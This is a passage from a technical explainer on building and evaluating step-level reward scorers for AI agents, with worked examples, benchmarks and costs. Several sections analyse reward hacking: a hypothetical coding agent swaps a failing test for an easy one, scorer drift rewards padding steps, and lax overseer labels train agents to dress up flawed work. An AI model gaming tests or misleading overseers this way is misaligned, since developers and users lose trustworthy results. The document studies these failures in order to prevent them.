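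A scorer that can't distinguish tired overseers' labels from the rest learns the average approval rate. If half the labels come from tired overseers, the good step still scores higher, at 75% against 57.5% for the flawed step. If tired overseers supply more than two thirds of the labels, the flawed step scores higher, and training an agent on the scores produces more fluent summaries of flawed work. If those summaries make overseers less attentive, the share of careless labels rises further.

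*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. It supports individual links in this loop with studies of automation and AI use, but it reports no experiment in which approval from tired people changed an agent through training. A rising acceptance rate doesn't show whether this happens, because better suggestions and less careful users would both raise it. Cursor's 28% increase could reflect either, particularly as the training also rewarded acceptance.

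Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between tasks, checking whether they spend less time on reviews while approving just as often, and planting known errors to see whether they notice. Lightman and colleagues had already used planted errors with paid raters. Candidates had to match the researchers' judgement on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Each later round hid 10 to 20 more test problems among the real ones, and the researchers removed raters whose quality slipped too far. Planting errors is harder in a deployed coding tool, because it means putting bugs into customers' code.

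## Training a scorer on task outcomes

A designer can also learn step scores from how attempts ended, without human or model judgement. The easiest labels to produce give every step of a successful attempt a 1 and every step of a failed attempt a 0. In the six-step repair, opening the wrong module gets a 1 like every other step. But if attempts that open that module fail more often, a model trained on many attempts will learn to predict a lower chance of success at that step. Each label is a very noisy estimate because it comes from a single attempt.

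### Restarting and counting

Monte Carlo labelling takes more samples at each step. A program restores the state after the step, has a policy try to finish the task several times, and labels the step with the fraction of these attempts, called rollouts, that succeed. For example, if the agent finds the faulty function and five of eight rollouts from that point pass the tests, the step gets a label of 0.625.

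This takes a lot of compute for agents. In the SWE-bench set-up mentioned earlier, an attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Running eight rollouts from every turn, each half as long as a full attempt on average, would use as many tokens as 256 full attempts, or about 34 million, to label one trajectory.

The labels are still noisy. With a true success rate *p* and *N* rollouts, the standard error is

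$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At *p* = 0.60 and *N* = 8, the standard error is about 0.17. Progress is harder to measure because it is the difference between two such estimates. Writing the regression test raises predicted success from 0.60 to 0.65, but with eight rollouts from each point, the estimate of that 0.05 change has a standard error of 0.24. For the change to equal two standard errors, each point needs about 750 rollouts.

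A scorer doesn't need every label to be accurate, since random errors average out over many similar steps. A biased label is a bigger problem. Many projects in mathematics label a step 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, which gives a label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ:

| True success rate | Labelled 1 with 8 rollouts | Labelled 1 with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
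| 0.20 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.35 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Extra rollouts make this rule less informative about predicted success, because the rule tests whether success is still possible. That test is reasonable for a proof, where a false line should invalidate the proof. For the date bug, the rule would almost always give a 1 both before and after the agent opens the wrong module.

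*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset labelled this way, with 16 rollouts for each of 3.17 million steps in visual reasoning problems. Only 3.6% of the steps were labelled 0. Many of the steps labelled 1 had very few successful rollouts, and Li and colleagues argue that these behave like wrong steps mislabelled as 1.

They then selected solutions that had both good and bad steps and whose good steps had high success rates. Training on the best 10% by this measure matched training on the full dataset. This saves training compute but not labelling compute, because the selection relies on success rates from completed rollouts.

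### Labels from the scorer's own predictions

Temporal-difference labelling avoids restarts by using the scorer's later predictions to correct its earlier ones. If the scorer gives 0.35 after one step and 0.60 after the next, the earlier prediction was probably too low. The last step is labelled with the real outcome, and training gradually carries that information back to earlier steps.

Xi and colleagues combine these corrections using generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let *M*ₜ be the scorer's current prediction after step *t*, with the real outcome in place of the last prediction. Without discounting, the new label is

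$$\hat Q_t=M_{t-1}+\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\left(M_{t+k}-M_{t+k-1}\right)$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. Suppose the scorer's current predictions for the date bug match the invented probabilities. The label for opening the wrong module then depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Label for opening the wrong module |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

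At λ = 0 the label depends entirely on the scorer and inherits its errors, while at λ = 1 it is the attempt's outcome, which is a noisy single sample. Xi and colleagues use 0.95, which keeps labels close to the outcome in short tasks. The outcome's weight in the first step's label is λ raised to the number of later steps, so at 0.95 it is 0.77 in a 6-step attempt, 0.38 in a 20-step attempt and 0.006 in a 100-step attempt. In a long coding task, the same setting would make early labels depend almost entirely on the scorer's predictions.

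### AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues' scorer, AgentPRM, learns both predicted success, which they call promise, and progress. If *Q̂* is a label and *M* the prediction, the loss for one step is

$$\tfrac12\left(M_t-\hat Q_t\right)^2+\beta\left[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2$$

with β = 1. Suppose the labels fall from 0.45 to 0.35 when the agent opens the wrong module. A scorer that predicts 0.55 and then 0.45 is too high by 0.10 both times, but it gets the fall right, so its progress loss is zero. A scorer that predicts 0.35 and then 0.45 is also wrong by 0.10 both times, but it turns a fall into a rise and incurs a progress loss of 0.04. Perfect predictions would make both parts zero, so the second part only changes which errors the scorer learns to avoid.

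The experiments used WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as fetching an object) and TextCraft (where the agent makes Minecraft items from text recipes). Attempts had a limit of 6 steps in WebShop and 20 in the other two. The comparison scorers were an outcome model, which judges whole attempts, and a promise-only model, which is trained on the attempt's outcome at every step. The table shows beam search at its widest setting, 8×8, with an agent based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The numbers are success rates for WebShop and TextCraft and average rewards for BabyAI.

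| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The WebShop lead is nearly three standard errors, which is large even for a test of 100 tasks. The TextCraft lead is less certain, and on BabyAI the promise-only model does about as well.

AgentPRM did not always score highest. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, the promise-only scorer got 84.6 and AgentPRM got 82.9 in the narrowest search, 2×2. Training the same model on its own successful attempts, without search, gave 39.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% for AgentPRM at 2×2. On TextCraft, this training gave 32.9%, which AgentPRM matched only at 8×8.

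The paper's claimed eightfold reduction in compute refers to how many finished attempts the agent must sample before a scorer picks the best one, not to labelling. Producing Monte Carlo labels took 1.9 times as many tokens as producing temporal-difference labels on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The scorer trained on temporal-difference labels also did better in WebShop's widest search, at 76.0% against 70.5% for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels.

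That comparison is somewhat unfair to Monte Carlo labelling. Xi and colleagues labelled a step 1 if any of 16 rollouts succeeded, so even a step with a 20% chance of success would nearly always get a 1. They also started the Monte Carlo labels from one attempt per task, while the temporal-difference labels used 16. Using the share of successful rollouts as the label would have shown more clearly how much of the gain came from the temporal-difference method.

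### Step rewards from ranked attempts

Restarts are sometimes impossible because an agent can't undo actions such as sending an email. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) instead compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning with its reference policy, normally the model before that training. A step scores higher if training made it more likely, so there is no need to train a separate scorer. Zhang describes StepAgent, which also avoids restarts by inferring step rewards from expert demonstrations.

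Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, keep a scorer but train it on whole attempts. Their method goes by two names, online process reward learning and iStar. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and an outcome check sorts them into better and worse ones. A second language model, usually a copy of the agent's starting model, then learns to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, relative to the agent's recent policy. The reward for a step is

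$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid\text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid\text{history})}$$

where π_φ is the second model, π_old is the agent's recent policy and β is 0.05. If the second model finds an action 1.5 times as probable as the agent did, the action earns about +0.020. If it finds it half as probable, the action earns about −0.035. The program rescales these rewards within each group of attempts and adds them to the usual comparison of outcomes.

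The training loss for a pair of attempts depends only on their total rewards:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_t r_t^{+}-\sum_t r_t^{-}\right)$$

Here + marks the better attempt and − marks the worse one. Liu and colleagues show that this loss corresponds to a reward function for single steps, but that function may credit the wrong steps. If successful attempts at the date bug often begin by listing the project's files, listing files can earn a reward whether or not it helps. Each action includes the reasoning the agent writes before acting, so the method also rewards styles of reasoning that tend to accompany success.

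Averaged over three runs, the method raised WebShop success from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5%. GiGPO, which compares steps taken in identical states, reached 84.1%. Its results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The method had a clearer lead on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where some moves can't be undone. It succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for GiGPO and 86.3% for outcome rewards alone.

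The method also works where no program can check the outcome. In SOTOPIA, agents with private goals hold conversations, and GPT-4o rates how well they achieved those goals on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper reports improvements of up to 14% when the agent talks with a copy of itself and up to 48% when it talks with GPT-4o. These figures appear to be rises of 0.14 and 0.48 points, for example from 6.68 to 7.16, so the relative gains are closer to 2% and 7%.

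### Watching the answer become easier to predict

Search tasks often have one short correct answer, which the designer knows during training. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this answer to score each tool call without restarts or a trained scorer. After each call, the program gives the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the agent's starting model and computes the probability that this model assigns to the correct answer. A call that returns a useful page should raise this probability.

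Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after *k* calls. It is at most zero, and closer to zero means more predictable. With a small constant ε, the remaining gap is *d*ₖ = −ℓₖ + ε, and the credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap always earns a credit of log 2, about 0.69. Tao and colleagues compare two calls that each raised ℓ by about 3.55. The call that raised it from −5.12 to −1.57 earned 1.18, while the call that raised it from −10.66 to −7.11 earned 0.41 because most of its gap remained. The credits in an attempt add up to log(*d*₀/*d*_T), which depends only on the first and last gaps, so rereading a page earns no extra credit.

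A search often pays off only when the agent opens one of the results. The training reward therefore averages a call's own credit with that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. One of the paper's examples asks for the manager of a suicide-prevention programme on the railways. Applying the formula to its four calls, before the method adds anything for the final outcome, gives these values:

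| Call | Own credit | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First call | +1.63 | +0.06 |
| Opens an unhelpful page | −1.03 | +0.82 |
| Opens another unhelpful page | −1.04 | +2.11 |
| Opens the page that names him | +6.05 | +6.05 |

The look-ahead was meant to credit early searches for later finds, but here it rewards two unhelpful pages because they came just before a useful one. It also breaks the exact cancellation that protects against padding. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, moderate look-ahead raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, from 30.0% to 35.6%, while the longest setting lowered it to 28.9%. Giving the step credits too much weight relative to the outcome reduced accuracy to 31.1%.

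| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Four-benchmark average, 4B | Four-benchmark average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

Ordinary outcome rewards account for about four fifths of the rise from 7.2% to 35.6% that Tao and colleagues emphasise. Step credit adds 5.6 points for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger one. At both sizes, step credit improved on GRPO on all four benchmarks. Three of those benchmarks used the open web, although training used a closed collection of documents.

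The method suits questions with one short answer. A date-parsing bug, by contrast, may have dozens of correct patches, so rewarding steps that make one reference patch more predictable would penalise an agent that found another. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that long or open-ended outputs need a different measure. For programming tasks, they suggest measuring progress in running the code.

### Correcting noisy labels

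Most work on correcting Monte Carlo labels comes from mathematics, where researchers compare the labels with human judgements of correctness. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a correct step can be labelled wrong because a weak model fails to finish the problem from there, and that a mistake can be labelled correct because a strong model repairs it.

Their correction divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. They use this softer label for steps near the first apparent error, because the model tends to place that error slightly too late. To save compute, they restart only from solutions with wrong answers, on problems the model usually solves, and treat every step as good in solutions to those problems with correct answers. Labelling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model then took only 6% of the usual inference compute. On ProcessBench,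 which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution, the F1 score rose from 19.9 to 59.1. This score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) first use a language model to find rollouts that explicitly correct the step being labeled, and stop counting them as successes for that step. They then train a scorer, replace labels that differ sharply from its predictions with those predictions, and train again. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 with the first stage and 57.4 with both.

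The practical benefit was smaller. When a scorer trained on raw labels picked one of eight solutions, average accuracy was 71.5%, below the 72.7% from generating a single solution without a scorer. Using both corrections raised accuracy to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from taking the most common answer. Replacing labels with the scorer's own predictions can reinforce mistakes it has already learned.

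These corrections don't apply directly to agents. Xie and colleagues regard a step's correctness as independent of who continues, so they treat any effect of the continuing policy as noise, but predicted success is supposed to depend on that policy. If an agent reliably presses "back" after a wrong click, the click does little harm, and a filter that counts every such recovery as a failure would exaggerate the harm. Ding and colleagues' division has a similar problem. The date agent's success rate from the start is 0.40, so success rates of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85 all become 1, and the scores no longer show the progress between them.

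### What the scorer inherits

A scorer trained on outcomes learns what was useful to the policy that finished the attempts, so it will treat a regression test as worthless if that policy never runs it. Labels also go out of date as training improves the agent. Liu and colleagues address this by retraining their scorer on the agent's latest attempts, so the reward keeps changing while the agent learns.

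TRACE depends in the same way on its frozen reader model. In one failed attempt, the question was how many of three women shared a surname, and the correct answer was 2. The agent searched an incomplete page for the name "Bush" and found no matches. This made the correct answer much less predictable to the reader model, so the search got a credit of −4.05. The search itself did no harm, but the lack of matches led the reader model to the wrong conclusion, and then the agent too.

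The scorer also learns every flaw in the outcome check. Random flaws are less harmful than those that particular actions can exploit. If a test suite wrongly passes one in ten failed attempts regardless of what the agent did, success rates of 0.35 and 0.60 become 0.415 and 0.64, so the better step still scores higher. But suppose the date agent replaces the failing test with an easy one, and 95% of rollouts from there pass. Writing the genuine regression test leads to a pass only 65% of the time, so a scorer that predicts passes accurately will score the replacement 0.30 higher. More rollouts would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

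Neither of the corrections from mathematics would catch this. Ding and colleagues' division uses the same outcome check for both success rates. Xie and colleagues' filter would remove nothing, because the easy test would pass without the agent visibly correcting anything. The designer has to repair the check, for example by running a protected copy of the original test, then regrade the saved attempts and retrain the scorer.

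## Testing and comparing scorers before training

A designer can test a scorer on saved attempts before any agent trains on it. The right test depends on what the score should predict, and a scorer can do well on one test and badly on another. No test on saved attempts can cover every step the scorer will have to rate, because an agent in training will find steps that those attempts don't contain.

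### Agreement with expert labels

The most direct test compares the scorer's judgments with experts' labels for the same steps. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of steps on which they agree, but it is misleading when most steps are good. *SeekJudge* (2026) includes CUAStepBench, which has 278 computer-use tasks in 177 applications, with a human label on every step. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a scorer that approves every step is about 90% accurate.

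Suppose another scorer flags 600 steps, of which 300 are errors. It has flagged 300 good steps and missed 200 errors, so it is 90% accurate, the same as the scorer that approves everything, even though it found most of the errors. Its precision, the share of flagged steps that are errors, is 50%. Its recall, the share of errors that it flagged, is 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 55%. The scorer that approves everything has an F1 of zero. *SeekJudge* reports F1 because errors are rare.

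F1 still counts every error equally, so missing a step that deletes a user's files counts no more than missing a clumsy search. *CUARewardBench* (2025), another test for computer-use agents, labels only key good and bad actions, according to *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*. This focuses the test on steps that matter, but it can't measure how often a scorer wrongly flags routine steps. Human experts also make mistakes, and one who judged whole attempts in CUAStepBench, which deliberately keeps hard cases, reached an F1 of 82.2%.

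A related test checks whether the scorer finds the first error in each attempt. Each attempt counts equally, whatever its length, and one early mistake doesn't produce a dozen further labels. But the test ignores everything after the first error, including the four useful steps after the wrong-module mistake in the date-bug repair.

### Ranking, calibration and drift

Best-of-*N* selection can test a scorer without step labels. The agent makes *N* attempts at each task, the scorer picks one, and the designer counts how often the pick succeeds. The success rate of random picks is the baseline, and the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt is the upper limit. Picking successful attempts is useful in practice, but a scorer can do well on this test by examining only the final answer.

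AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can make a scorer look better than it is if the attempts come from different tasks. Suppose half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. A scorer that uses only the task description and outputs 0.9 or 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90, yet it gives every step zero progress. Comparing only attempts at the same task avoids this problem.

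A scorer is calibrated if about 70% of the states it scores at 0.7 lead to success. Two common measures compare each score *p* with the result *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Cross-entropy}=-\frac1n\sum_i\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower values are better for both measures. For example, an agent makes ten attempts at the date bug, and six succeed. Three scorers rate each attempt just after the agent finds the faulty function. Scorer A gives 0.80 to five attempts, four of which succeed, and 0.40 to the other five, two of which succeed. Scorer B gives 0.99 to the first group and 0.90 to the second. Scorer C gives every attempt 0.60.

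| Scorer | AUROC | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.80 or 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| B: 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| C: always 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A and B are equally good at choosing between attempts, but their step scores differ a lot. Moving from the weaker group to the stronger one gets a step score of 0.40 under A and only 0.09 under B. C is perfectly calibrated but useless for both purposes. Measures of ranking and measures of calibration therefore can't replace each other. A real test needs far more than ten attempts.

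A scorer can be well calibrated overall but still give scores that are too low early in a trajectory and too high near the end. Comparing the average score at different points across many attempts can reveal this. The average should stay constant because predicted success already averages over everything that might happen next. If the agent fixes the date bug 40% of the time, the average should stay near 0.40 at every point, provided that finished attempts remain in the average with their results. A rising average means that the scorer rewards agents for being further along. Scorer C would also pass this test, so passing rules out only this fault.

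### One set of scorers, two rankings

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared scorers with 7 billion parameters trained on Monte Carlo labels, on a language model's judgements of the same solutions, and on the human labels of PRM800K. A Monte Carlo label was 1 if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven sets of problems, and ProcessBench is the error-finding test mentioned earlier.

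| Labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three perform almost equally on best-of-8, and taking the most common answer did better than all of them, at 66.2%. Their order reverses on finding errors, where the gaps are wide and human labels come first even though their dataset is the smallest.

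Part of the explanation is that the two tests reward different things. Models often reach a right answer through a faulty step, and best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success. A scorer can therefore lose points for rejecting the solution, but not for missing the fault. Zhang and colleagues tested how well scorers found the error in solutions of this kind. A scorer trained on human labels averaged 38.2%, while one trained on an older Monte Carlo dataset averaged 3.8%.

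The noise in Monte Carlo labels is also most apparent on hard problems. On olympiad problems, the scorer trained on these labels located the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.3% of correct ones. With human labels, the figures were 35.7% and 87.3%.

Several published scorers had in effect come to score the answer. Zhang and colleagues identified the lowest-scoring step in each solution. For four of the scorers, this was the last step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. Developers who compare scorers by best-of-N alone will tend to choose ones like these.

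The remedy was to keep only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the language model's labels marked the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way reached 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

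The human labels cover a different set of solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. It also covers mathematics rather than agents, and ProcessBench tests only whether steps are correct. A poor ProcessBench score is strong evidence against using Monte Carlo labels to catch steps that are wrong in themselves, but weak evidence against using them to predict success.

### Raters on agent steps

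*AgentRewardBench*, which showed how leniently judges rate web agents, has expert labels for whole trajectories only. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 individual steps in 1,000 attempts by five agents. The tasks cover search questions, web research, tool calls and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task.

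Two experts labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as raters, including these:

| Rater | Steps labelled as the experts did | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
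| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1% | 40.7% |

For comparison, a rater that gave every step +1 would match the experts on about 63% of steps, going by the benchmark's statistics. GPT-5.2 is only eight points above that, and Qwen3-8B is below it. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two raters in detail, Gemini and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. These steps are hard to rate partly because it may not be clear whether a search was useful until the agent uses the result.

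The labels also have a weakness, because the experts could see suggestions from three models, including GPT-5.2. A separate group labelled 100 of the attempts without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. The suggestions may still have influenced the labels, but that can't explain Gemini's lead, because Gemini wasn't one of the three models.

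Better step labels also helped to select attempts, at least for the best raters. On the GAIA research questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning picked a correct attempt out of eight 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. Gemini improved from 56.6% to 58.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gains would be four questions for DeepSeek and one for Gemini.

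However, average step labels are a poor way to compare agents. The smallest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and had less time to make mistakes.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers on 984 pairs of tool calls, one correct and one plausible but wrong, so chance is 50%. Language models checked most of the pairs and people checked only some of them, so it isn't fully a benchmark of human labels. GPT-5 averaged 74.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 75.1%. Three mathematics scorers and Web-Shepherd, a scorer for web agents, got between 49% and 53%, so their accuracy didn't transfer to tool calls. A 4-billion-parameter scorer that Li and colleagues trained for this task came first, with 78.6%.

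That first place depends on one of the four subsets, BFCL, which was part of the scorer's training data. The scorer reached 86.4% there, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5 and 45.9% for Claude, but GPT-5 beat it on the other three subsets. It is odd for strong models to score below chance, especially when both had helped to check the labels. However, the checkers were asked a leading question, whether the labelled action was better than the alternative, while the test shuffled the two actions. Some BFCL pairs also depend on details that a general model may not know, such as a copy command that accepts only names in the current folder. Even so, the labels in this subset are worth rechecking before anyone relies on the ranking.

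When Li and colleagues had different models choose among eight candidates on two of the subsets, the models with higher benchmark accuracy improved the agent more. Models with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) describes labels on 1,794 coding-agent attempts with more than 63,000 steps in total. Labelling everything by hand would have been too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people reviewed each complete attempt and decided every final label. The labels were made to study how failures begin and develop, but similar labels could also be used to test a scorer.

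### Predicting success before an attempt ends

A step scorer for long tasks has to judge unfinished work. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. A language model reads several unfinished attempts at the same issue, writes a weighted rubric for them, and scores each attempt against it. The model can also use lessons from earlier tasks.

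The judge's ranking was useful when it compared attempts at the same step. When it ranked eight attempts by the agent Nemotron 3 Ultra after 20 steps, the top-ranked attempt went on to solve the issue 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. A critic that other developers had trained on the outcomes of other agents' attempts did about as well as random choice, with 57.8% at 20 steps and at most 60.4% at later points. Yao and colleagues attribute such results to the change of agent and harness between training and testing.

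The judge performed poorly when its scores were compared along a trajectory. The researchers took one Nemotron attempt at each of the 500 issues and had the judge score it every 10 steps, without other attempts for comparison. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. The final results were the same throughout, so an accurate predictor's average should have stayed level. Cross-entropy rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Always answering 0.5 would have given 0.693, so the judge was worse than that baseline from the start. It then grew more confident without becoming correspondingly more predictive. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a minority of failures with scores close to 1 could account for much of the rise.

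If a designer computed step scores by subtracting each of these levels from the next, the average step would earn about 0.005 just for coming later. Forty unnecessary steps would add 0.19, nearly as much as the edit that repairs the date bug. If training adds up all later rewards, the real outcome would cancel this gain at the end, but a myopic agent would keep it. Yao and colleagues likewise recommend their judge for comparing attempts of equal length, not as a general process reward model.

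They also tested a simple hand-written criterion, the share of the reference patch's files that the agent has touched. On 500 attempts by a smaller agent, Qwen 3.5 9B, the criterion's AUROC for predicting success peaked at 0.608 at step 25. The earlier date-bug checklist gave 0.10 for opening the faulty file, but this result suggests that such a milestone is a weak predictor of a successful repair. Agents often find the right file and then write the wrong patch. In the median attempt, the agent began editing at step 22 and testing its edits at step 28, so a score at step 10 or 20 must often be based on exploration alone.

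Before training, the rubrics agreed with the tests on which of two attempts was better in 72.9% of held-out pairs. That figure is optimistic because the researchers split the data by pair, so the same attempt could appear on both sides of the split. During training, the rubrics agreed with the tests on 60.9% of 21,938 new pairs. The agent trained on the rubrics' scores still solved 51.6% of test issues, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. The scores may have been useful in ways that agreement doesn't measure, though the reported uncertainty excludes variation between training runs.

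### Replacing people with a model

Suppose a team of programmers has labelled a few steps and wants a language model to label the rest. An accuracy of 80% isn't enough to decide whether the model's labels are acceptable, because the programmers also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding this, with a yes-or-no result, that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples.

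The test leaves out one person at a time. For each example, it compares how well the model and the absent person match the labels of the others. Let ρᶠ be the share of examples on which the model is as close as the person or closer, and ρʰ the share on which the person is as close as the model or closer. The model wins against that person if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$$

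where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. After a correction for running several tests at once, the model may replace the people if it wins against at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets of language and image tasks, at least one model passed with some prompt.

The allowance matters a lot when errors are rare. For example, if 10 of 100 agent steps are wrong, three programmers might each flag all 10, plus three good steps that neither of the others flags. A model that approves every step is then further from the group than a given programmer is on 10 steps, closer on three and equally close on 87, so ρᶠ is 0.90 and ρʰ is 0.97. Although the model has found no errors, it beats all three programmers and passes with ε = 0.2, but fails with ε = 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for unbalanced labels, and a designer could also include more faulty steps in the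 sample.

Even if the model passes fairly, the result shows only that it resembles the people who took part. If all three programmers trust any patch that passes its tests, a model with the same habit will do well.

### What 500,000 scored steps cost

The costs below are illustrations based on round numbers. Assume 10,000 coding attempts of 50 steps each, or 500,000 steps.

- A language-model rater that reads 20,000 tokens per step, at $2 per million tokens, costs $20,000.
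- People who spend one minute per step, at $30 an hour, cost $250,000.
- Eight rollouts from every step, with 25 steps left on average, take 100 million agent steps. At about 2,000 new tokens per step, roughly the figure in the SWE-bench set-up described earlier, that is 200 billion tokens, or $400,000 at the same price. Rereading the transcript at each step would add to this, and a smaller model would reduce it.
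- Checklists for 1,000 tasks, at half an hour each and the same wage, cost $15,000. Running them costs almost nothing.

The cheap options cost more when the designer needs precision. The noisy rater in the earlier example needed 18 ratings per state to measure changes to within 0.05, which would raise a $20,000 cost to $360,000. Training a scorer can reduce the cost of the expensive options, because the scorer generalises from a sample. At these rates, the 52,000 labels behind GUI-Shepherd would cost $26,000. A designer who already has many finished attempts can train a scorer on their outcomes without any restarts. The designer has to pay for a prompted rater again in every new training run, while a small trained scorer is cheap to run but needs new labels as the agent changes.

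| Source | Cost for 500,000 steps | Coverage | Accuracy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written criteria | About $15,000, mostly for writing | Stages that the designer foresaw and a program can detect | Reliable about the event itself, often weak as a predictor of success | High: anyone can read and rerun the rules |
| Language-model rater | $20,000 for one rating per step | Any step that the model can read and understand | Up to 82% agreement with experts on tool use; lenient, and can drift along a trajectory | Medium: the prompt is readable, but a stated reason may not explain the score |
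| Scorer trained on human approval | $250,000 to label every step, about $26,000 for a sample of 52,000 | Steps similar to those that people labelled | Best at finding errors in mathematics; limited by what raters can judge | Medium: people can inspect the labels but not the model's reasons |
| Scorer trained on outcomes | About $400,000 with restarts, far less with saved attempts | Tasks with an outcome check; restarts also need a state that a program can restore | Can predict success for the agent behind the labels; weak at finding errors and may not transfer to other agents | Low: a score comes with no reason, though outcomes are easy to audit |

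## Training an agent on step scores

A scorer that does well on saved attempts must also work in a training algorithm. The algorithm has to set how much each step score counts relative to the outcome reward, and how many later rewards count towards an action. Training on the same scores can produce an honest agent or a cheating one, depending on how many later rewards are counted.

### From scores to updates

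Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, alongside the agent. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and actions that bring more than it predicted become more likely. In its simplest form, without discounting, the advantage of step *t* is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k-V(s_t)$$

Each *r*ₖ is the score of step *k*, and the last one includes the outcome reward. If a designer instead added up all the scores and gave the total at the end, finding the faulty function at step 3 would also get credit for the scores of steps 1 and 2. A perfect critic would remove this error, because it could use the transcript to include the earlier steps' scores in its prediction. Real critics are imperfect, so giving each score at its own step makes the prediction easier.

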